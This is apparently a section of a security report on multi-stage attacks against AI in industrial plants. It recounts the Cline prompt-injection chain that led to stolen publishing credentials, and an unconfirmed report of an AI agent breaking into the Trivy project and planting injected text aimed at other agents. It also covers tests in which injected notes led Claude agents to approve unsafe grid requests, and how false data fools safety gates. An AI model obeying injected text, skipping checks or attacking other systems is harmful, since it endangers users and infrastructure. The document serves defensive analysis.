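The clearest real case of a multi-stage attack on an AI system happened at Cline, a company that makes an AI programming assistant. It did not involve an industrial plant.

According to the company's own account (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*), Cline set up Claude in December 2025 to read and sort the problem reports that users post on its public project page. Anyone could post a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it, so instructions hidden in a report's title could make Claude run an attacker's program.

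That machine had few permissions, but it shared temporary storage with the automated job that published new versions of the software each night. An attacker could leave altered files there for the nightly job to use, and so steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software. This technique, called cache poisoning, differs from data poisoning because no model learns from the altered files.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes. But while replacing the credentials, the staff deleted the wrong one and left a valid credential for npm, a public library of software packages. On 17 February someone used it to publish an altered version of one of Cline's programs.

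Users downloaded the altered version roughly 4,000 times in the eight or so hours it was available, according to Likhith (2026). It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they had not asked for, and was otherwise the same as the previous release. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs who considered the overall impact low.

Rizwan explains how prompt injection could have exposed the credential but doesn't state outright that the thief used it. The best evidence that the thief did comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury searched a public archive of activity on GitHub, which hosts Cline's project, and found a deleted report from 28 January with injected text in its title. The text resembled Khan's tests, which had been visible in a public copy of the project. In a note in the AI Incident Database, Khan says he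 tested only on such a copy, never on Cline's own project.

Bargury attributes the theft to the account that posted this report, and says he is highly confident that its owner was not Khan. He also thinks the owner wanted to demonstrate the weakness, because the altered package did little harm. But he could not recover the program that the injected text led to, so he can only infer the theft. Almost three weeks passed before the altered package appeared, and someone else could have exploited the same weakness in that time. Prompt injection was very probably the first step, but the public evidence does not quite prove it.

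AI was the target, since this route existed only because Cline let a model read public reports and run commands. Each stage also supplied what the next one needed, from the first command to the publishing credential. However, everything after the injection was ordinary computer crime, with no further attack on a model.

A second case from the same weeks is less certain. In *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension*, the vendor grith claims that an AI agent broke into the project behind Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The agent then reportedly published an add-on for programmers containing injected text aimed at other AI agents. If this is right, an AI agent carried out the attack and other AI agents were among its targets. The claim needs independent confirmation, and publishing such text does not prove that another agent followed it.

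A similar attack could reach a plant through a supplier. If the company that maintains the waterworks' anomaly detector let an AI model sort its bug reports, with the same permissions Claude had at Cline, an outsider could tamper with the next update without accessing the waterworks' own systems. Slow industrial updates would help here, because a plant that tests software for weeks would not have installed a package that was online for eight hours. But a less conspicuous change might go unnoticed for longer than the tests take.

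### Rare or unseen?

None of these incidents connects an attack on a plant's AI to a physical effect. The 36 cases in Brodt and colleagues' study of promptware don't include a plant. Help Net Security's account of about forty industrial incidents from the second quarter of 2026 describes mostly phishing, backdoors and ransomware, and where it mentions AI, the attackers were using AI as a tool. This could be because the full chain hardly ever happens or because nobody recognises it when it does.

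Such attacks are probably rare. The security company Waterfall counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington told TechTarget that organised criminals usually want money and have little interest in causing physical harm. Attackers also try to read data from industrial devices much more often than they try to change it. Between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated read requests, while the attempts to write data all came from one machine, Help Net Security reports. Attackers who want to cause damage also have easier ways to do it than poisoning a detector.

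But 57 is a small number, and even a perfect record would leave a good deal of room for such attacks. Suppose investigators had examined all 57 and found no attack on a plant's AI. If such attacks normally made up a share *p* of the total, and the cases were independent, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − *p*)⁵⁷.

This drops below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 5%, so the result would still be compatible with almost three such attacks a year. If investigators could recognise only one in five of them, the limit on *p* would rise from 5% to about 26%.

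Such attacks probably often go unrecognized. A copy of fast16 sat in VirusTotal, a public malware collection, for nearly a decade, and almost no security product flagged it. The first public analysis came more than twenty years after the malware was created. At the refrigeration plant, the engineers first expected a mechanical fault. Harrington says many industrial sites do little more than keep an inventory of their devices and rely on a separation from the internet that mostly no longer exists.

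Attackers who use AI as a tool are also easier to discover than attackers who target a plant's AI. Anthropic found the espionage campaign of November 2025 by monitoring its own service, and investigators in Mexico were able to study the AI-written scripts because they survived. In the Cline case, Bargury found the deleted report in a public archive. An attack on the waterworks' detector would leave traces mainly in the plant's records, which are often sparse. Training a surrogate elsewhere would leave no traces in those records.

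No combined attack of this kind is known to have destroyed equipment. This is more likely because such destruction is rare than because it stays hidden, since serious damage usually leads to an investigation. The earlier steps can more easily stay hidden. An attacker could steal the data needed to copy a plant's detector, or the plant could retrain the detector on falsified readings, without anything breaking. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried these steps.

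The table sets the incidents side by side.

| Incident | Links that occurred | Who established it | Target or tool | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, 2026 | Break-in to the office network and discovery of a route towards OT; the attempt to cross failed | Gambit Security and Dragos | Tool | None found |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 advisory | Access to exposed controllers; reading and writing of data | NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA | Tool | None reported |
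| Controllers in US water, energy and government facilities, since March 2026 | Access to controllers, theft of project files, false data on screens | CISA, the FBI and other US agencies | No AI reported | None reported beyond the false displays |
| fast16, from 2005 | Spread within a network and corruption of simulations | SentinelLABS and Symantec | No AI | Unknown |
| Israeli refrigeration plant, 2026 | Access to controllers and harmful settings | Profero | No AI reported | Three compressors destroyed |
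| ZionSiphon, 2026 | None in a plant; the malware deleted itself | Darktrace, Dragos and others | Tool, according to Dragos | None |
| Cline, 2026 | Prompt injection (very probable), theft of a credential, altered software | Rizwan for the company; Bargury for the injected text | Target | Not industrial |
| Trivy, 2026 | Break-in by an AI agent; injected text aimed at other agents | grith only, unconfirmed | Both, if the account is right | Not industrial |

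## Defences that work across the stages

A defender can stop a multi-stage attack by blocking any step the attacker needs. In Monterrey, a login page apparently kept the intruder from reaching the water utility's controls, although every earlier step had worked. Additional defences help less if the same false data or stolen password can defeat them all.

### Choosing which link to cut

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the attacker had a 0.18 chance of manipulating the waterworks' readings undetected. The attacker had to get into the network, so if the waterworks halves the chance of that, from 0.5 to 0.25, the overall chance also halves, to 0.09. Extraction was optional, so making it impossible lowers the overall chance only to 0.10, because the attacker can go ahead without a surrogate.

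Now suppose the waterworks adds a checker that examines every change to the chlorine dose before it takes effect. If the checker misses 10% of the attacks that reach it, the total becomes

0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018.

That 10% may come from a test in which the checker worked from correct data. In this attack, the readings are already false. If the checker relies on the same readings as the anomaly detector, it might miss 70% of the attacks that got past the detector, and the total falls only to

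0.18 × 0.7 = 0.126.

The relevant figure is therefore the checker's miss rate on attacks that have already passed the earlier defences. The same applies to further checkers. A second checker that also misses 10% lowers the total from 0.018 to 0.0018 if its misses are independent of the first's, but leaves it at 0.018 if it misses exactly the same attacks.

Chu recommends independent controls at different layers of an AI agent for this reason, but finds that existing defences cluster around the best-studied attacks. A plant that buys several popular products may have overlapping defences against one stage of an attack and none against another.

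### The joint guidance, link by link

The joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies contains five measures that each cut a different link.

| Measure | Link it cuts | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Push data out of the plant, with no standing access back in | From a compromised office or vendor AI system to the controllers | Theft of the exported data; false advice that staff act on |
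| Human approval of active control | From a manipulated model's output to the equipment | A proposal convincing enough to approve |
| Fallback to conventional automation | From a faulty model to a lasting physical effect | Harm done before anyone notices the fault |
| Supplier transparency | From an unknown AI feature or connection to the plant | Tampering that the supplier hasn't noticed |
| No safety decisions by language models | From injected text to the loss of the last protection | Hazards that the safety system doesn't cover |

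The waterworks could have a server at the edge of its plant network push copies of the readings to the office, and block any connection from the office back to the plant. CISA suggests one-way transfers and intermediate storage that staff can audit. An attacker who took over the office assistant through prompt injection would get some readings but no path to the PLC. This design does little against poisoning, since the server sends false readings along with true ones. It also doesn't suit a model whose output has to return to the plant, such as an optimiser that adjusts the chlorine set point.

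For models that only advise, CISA recommends putting their proposals through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. For models that update the control logic, it suggests using safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to decide when a person should step in. However, an operator who checks a proposal on a SCADA screen showing falsified readings has the same problem as the checker in the example. The guidance therefore also recommends training staff to compare a model's output with separate instruments or their own senses.

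Fallback requires operators to decide in advance when to stop trusting the model. CISA advises them to set performance and safety thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and to include ways of bypassing the AI in their incident plans. At the waterworks, the PLC could go back to a fixed chlorine set point. This would work well after an obvious failure, but a compromised model that stays within the thresholds would not trigger the fallback.

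Transparency lets operators see which links exist, though it doesn't block anything by itself. CISA wants contracts to require details of a product's AI features, a list of its software components and the location of any hosted models. Vendors should also report signs that their AI can give improper advice, and operators should be able to switch AI features off.

According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can invent plausible answers. This advice concerns reliability, but following it also means that an attacker who controls every model still can't disable the safety instrumented system, provided the system is truly independent. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) includes Trisis, which attacked safety systems directly, in its list of past malware built for industrial targets.

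### Judging an action by its consequences

Researchers have also designed automatic checks for the moment when an AI agent proposes an action. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes one for agents that help run a power grid. The attacker can put text in the documents the agent reads but can't send commands to the equipment. TwinGridShield ignores that text and examines only what the proposed action would do:

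1. The agent proposes one action from a fixed list: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some load, or do nothing.
2. The software checks that the action has a valid format and refers to real equipment.
3. It applies the action to a digital copy of the grid and calculates the resulting power flows.
4. It checks whether any part of the grid would lose its connection, any line or generator would exceed its limits, or too many customers would lose power.
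5. If the action passes, the software releases it. Otherwise nothing happens, and a person receives a list of the violated limits.

If *x* is the present state of the grid, *a* the action, *f̂*(*x*, *a*) the predicted result and *S* the set of safe states, the software releases a valid action only when

*f̂*(*x*, *a*) ∈ *S*.

Rafy tested this on a simulated grid with 14 nodes, using a random generator in place of a language model. The generator proposed unsafe actions in 421 of 500 trials. A format check alone let all 421 through, a filter for suspicious text let 210 through, and TwinGridShield let none through.

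The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same grid model decided which actions counted as unsafe. As Rafy acknowledges, the result shows that the software follows its own rule. In the more informative test, the digital copy differed from the simulated grid.

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions accepted when load readings were wrong | Unsafe actions accepted when line capacities were overstated |
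|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong load readings did less harm than overstated capacities because the load errors were random, up to the stated size in either direction, and partly cancelled out. The overstated capacities all erred in the same direction. An attacker who falsified the load readings would choose errors that add up, so 5.63% is probably too optimistic for a deliberate attack.

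### When the checker sees the same false data

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested such a deliberate attack on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. The grid operator limits how much power each installation may export, and an agent can ask to raise that limit. Exporting more power raises the local voltage, which must not exceed 105% of nominal. A conventional safety gate estimates the present voltages, adds the predicted rise and approves the request if the result is within the voltage limit.

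The attacker controls the data that the solar installations report through their vendors' cloud services. Few other measurements can contradict this data, so the attacker can make the voltages look lower than they are without setting off the standard tests for bad data. The gate would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests with correct data, but under attack it approved 95% of them because it relied on the same false estimate as the agent.

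Stricter limits didn't solve the problem. With a safety margin of 1%, the gate still approved 22% of the unsafe requests and rejected every safe one, since all the requests in the test were close to the limit. Taking a second reading from the solar installations didn't help either, because the attacker could falsify that too.

Xia therefore added evidence from customers' smart meters, which the attacker doesn't control:

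1. The conventional gate must approve the request.
2. The new gate selects the four metered points where the request should raise the voltage most. The agent has no say in this choice.
3. It adds the predicted rise to each meter's own reading and checks that the sum stays within the limit.
4. It carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the actual change with the prediction.
5. If any check fails, it rejects the request and refers it to an operator.

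The third step checks, for each meter *j*,

*y*ⱼ + Δ*v̂*ⱼ ≤ *V*ₘₐₓ,

where *y*ⱼ is the meter reading, Δ*v̂*ⱼ the predicted rise and *V*ₘₐₓ the voltage limit. The estimated voltage, which the attacker has falsified, no longer appears.

With this gate, approvals of unsafe requests fell from 95% to 3.1%. The gate also rejected 22% of safe requests, but this figure would be much lower in normal operation, where most requests aren't so close to the limit.

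In Xia's tests, the gate approved 8% of unsafe requests when it checked them directly against the four independent readings and 32% when it fed those readings into the voltage estimate, at settings meant to give both methods the same rate of false rejections. Feeding the readings into the estimate corrected only about a sixth of the attacker's distortion, because the estimate blends them with many false values.

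The first version of the new gate predicted the voltage rise from the solar installations' reported output. An attacker could therefore make a higher limit look harmless by falsely reporting that the installations were already near full power. This let 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia changed the gate to start from the limits the operator had set, which the attacker can't alter. Attacks designed for the repaired gate got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% for the version that blends the readings into the estimate.

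A check that is independent of an attacker can still be vulnerable to other errors. If the grid's records assign a solar installation to the wrong electrical phase, both the grid model and the interpretation of the meter readings can be wrong. In such cases, the full gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, which is better than the conventional gate's 42% but much worse than its own result against the original attack. Xia also cites a classic experiment in which separately developed programs failed together more often than chance would predict, so having two teams write two checkers doesn't guarantee independence either.

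*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes responses to an attack and a forecasting model simulates each one before it is carried out. On the SWaT water-treatment data, this performed better than two older kinds of neural network. But a forecast of a water plant normally starts from the plant's own readings. If those readings are false, the language model and the forecasting model may both be wrong in the same way.

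### A short list of permitted actions

Another way to limit the damage is to allow a model very few actions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way for a language model that reads security alerts and recommends responses. All the model's inputs and outputs pass through a software proxy.

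1. Monitoring software on each computer sends events to a central manager, which groups related alerts into an incident.
2. The proxy asks a language model whether the log text only describes an attack or contains instructions. It blocks text with instructions.
3. The main model chooses from a short list of responses: block a network address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script prepared by the manager.
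4. The proxy checks the answer for personal data and details of the network.
5. The manager checks that the target has the right format and inserts it into a prepared command. The model never writes a command itself.

The researchers tested the input check on 200 malicious texts and 1,000 harmless log lines. The model recognised 25.0% of the malicious texts without the proxy and 94.5% with it. The proxy wrongly blocked one harmless line. Most of the malicious texts were harmful requests from public collections, placed inside log entries. The 94.5% may not apply to the plausible false diagnoses that deceived the IT agents in the study by Pasquini and colleagues, because those are quite different.

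In a live trial with three simulated intrusions, 54 alerts led to 41 proposed actions, of which 36 were correct. One named the wrong target, in a format that the manager would have rejected. The other four proposed blocking an address when the expected response was to disable a stolen account. The short list allowed those four because it limits the kinds of action that can be proposed but doesn't check whether the right one was chosen. In a plant, blocking the wrong address could cut the SCADA server off from a PLC. All 41 actions were held for human approval, and none ran.

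Koutidis and colleagues think the design suits OT but tested it only on ordinary computers and web services. They also sent each log entry through the proxy separately, so the tests didn't cover an injection spread over several entries.

*AGATE* (2026) addresses harmful combinations of individually harmless actions. In its example, maintenance instructions tell an agent to read a value from a local file and put it in an internet address record. Both steps are routine, but together they can publish private data. AGATE tracks where data came from and checks each action against the operator's declared rules and a ledger of permissions that expire with use. It makes this decision without a language model. AGATE works with general software agents, but the same idea could prevent an office assistant from passing details of the anomaly detector to an outsider.

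### Tracing data and models to their source

Data provenance is a record of where data came from and which systems handled it. It helps show whether two checks are independent. At the waterworks, the SCADA screen, the historian and the anomaly detector may all show the same chlorine value, but they got it from one probe. A water sample taken by hand and tested in the laboratory does not depend on that probe, so it can reveal that the probe's reading is false.

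Provenance records need protection against later changes. TwinGridShield gives each entry *r*ₜ in its decision log a digest *h*ₜ, which is a checksum of the entry and the previous digest:

*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ).

Changing an old entry also changes every later digest. A historian could use the same method to detect attack records inserted into the archive. The method wouldn't help against a sensor whose readings drift slowly towards an attack, because those readings are already false when the historian first stores them.

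A fixed reference set could catch some of that slow poisoning. Engineers keep a set of readings with known correct answers, including past faults, where the training system can't alter it. They run every retrained detector on the set and hold back any version that misses a fault the previous version caught. Like other accuracy tests, this can miss a backdoor, and an attacker who knows the set's contents can avoid the faults it covers.

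Signed models protect a later stage. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording digests or signed versions of everything that affects an agent's behaviour, including its model, instructions, tools and an approved copy of its memory. Any change then counts as a new release that someone has to review. This would expose a swapped model file or a false rule in an assistant's memory if the approved version was clean. For a detector that the plant retrains every week, a signature shows who approved the latest version but not whether its training data was accurate.

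These measures complement the checks on actions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that restricting an agent's actions can't fully neutralise poisoning of its earlier inputs, and that the restrictions are still needed when the inputs are reliable.

### Does established OT security cover embedded AI?

Under IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, operators divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs. The zones may communicate only through defined connections called conduits. At the waterworks, the PLCs and SCADA server might form one zone, the gas safety system another and the office a third.

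Some practitioners think this is nearly enough. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues that plants that follow the standard should face little risk from embedded AI. The plant's network blocks a model from communicating outside its zone unless someone has allowed it. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, agrees that AI doesn't fundamentally change how plants should manage security. An IBM survey cited in the article gives this view some support. It found that 97% of the organisations that reported breaches involving their AI lacked proper access controls for it, which is a familiar weakness. But those breaches were in business systems rather than on plant floors.

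Sean Tufts of Claroty, a company that sells OT security, wants plants to validate models from other companies before using them. He points out that the designers of SCADA systems didn't have AI components or outside connections in mind. CISA notes that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety requirements of OT.

CISA's April 2026 guide goes further, calling traditional perimeter defences and implicit trust insufficient. It recommends zero trust, which assumes an intruder may already be inside and verifies each attempt at access. The guide extends the older approach more than it contradicts it. CISA aligned it with IEC 62443, and *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology* (Jamison, 2026) lists zones and conduits among the guide's priorities.

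Reynolds's case is strong when the danger is a connection that shouldn't exist, such as a controller contacting its vendor's cloud without permission. But zones don't check whether the data in a permitted connection is true. A false chlorine reading reaches the historian through the proper conduit, and a poisoned model can arrive in an approved update. In the example calculation, good zoning lowers the attacker's 0.5 chance of getting into the network, but it has much less effect on the later probabilities once the attacker can falsify readings.

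Many plants also can't apply the standard fully. John Strand, a security consultant quoted in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), considers such advice good but about 20 years late. Some old systems are so closely tied to the rest of the network that isolating them would disrupt the services they support.

### What the defences cost

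**Latency.** TwinGridShield made 95% of its decisions within 0.44 milliseconds, though on a very small grid. Xia's calculation was similarly fast, but obtaining smart-meter readings on demand takes minutes. The proxy of Koutidis and colleagues raised the median time for a call from 0.31 to 14 seconds, because most requests needed three calls to a language model. When a small model screened requests first, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but the system caught only 58% of malicious texts. Any of these checks is fast enough for a chlorine set point that changes every hour, but a circuit breaker that has to open immediately can't wait for them.

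**False alarms.** CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns, and it advises plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose one in 1,000 requests is an attack, and a gate stops 90% of attacks but also rejects 2% of safe requests. In 10,000 requests, it would stop 9 of the 10 attacks and reject about 200 safe requests, so only about 4% of its rejections would be correct.

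**Approval fatigue.** All three designs refer some or all decisions to a person. In this example, if operators got used to overriding the gate and approved half of the requests it rejected, about 4.5 of the 9 stopped attacks would go ahead. With the one the gate missed, 5.5 of the 10 attacks would succeed, raising the effective miss rate from 10% to 55%. None of the three studies measured how people respond to repeated approval requests.

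**Lost manual skill.** Fallback works only if staff can still run the plant without AI, and CISA warns that relying on AI can erode this ability. In November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* called for more attention to resilience during disruptions. It cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd. The water plant in Minot had to operate manually for only about 16 hours. Regular practice without AI would preserve the skill but sacrifice some of the efficiency the AI was meant to provide.

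### Tests against adaptive and combined attacks

Xia ran the closest thing to a multi-stage test of these defences, in which three Claude models decided on export requests. The attacker falsified the solar data and, in some trials, added a note saying that no verification was needed. The note helps the false data succeed if it leads the agent to skip a check that would have exposed the data. However, the attacker could do both from the start, so neither attack provided the access needed for the other.

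Without the note, the agents usually checked the smart meters without being told to, and none of the 174 unsafe requests led to a voltage violation. With the note, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. The independent-evidence gate would have stopped all three approvals.

In another test, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of trials and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations, because almost all the remaining violations were cases the gate had missed. A compulsory check can still matter when a system doesn't use the gate voluntarily. A simple program that never did so carried out all 52 unsafe requests under false data when the gate was optional and none when it was compulsory.

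The table compares this with the tests of other defences, including some from earlier sections.

| Defence | Attacker who adapts to it | Several attacks together | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinGridShield | Not tested | Not tested; one action at a time | Simulated grid, with random proposals |
| Gate with independent evidence | Tested with a fixed pool of 18 candidate attacks; 20% of unsafe requests got through after the repair | False data with an injected note | Simulated grid, with Claude models as agents |
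| Proxy and short action list | Not tested; fixed set of malicious texts | Three separate intrusion scenarios | Ordinary computer logs |
| Two detectors with different sequence lengths | Tested; the poisoning succeeded but needed far more samples | Not tested | Artificial signals |
| Removal of outside text from telemetry (AIOpsShield) | Not tested; repeated the original attacks | Not tested | IT systems |
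| Labels, word removal and fixed answers | Not tested | Not tested | Artificial security logs |

The attacker in the test of Xia's gate adapted to the gate but didn't use injected text. The agents faced injected text, but from an attacker who didn't adapt to their checks. None of the tests in the table started with a poisoned model or a stolen surrogate and followed the attack through to a physical process.
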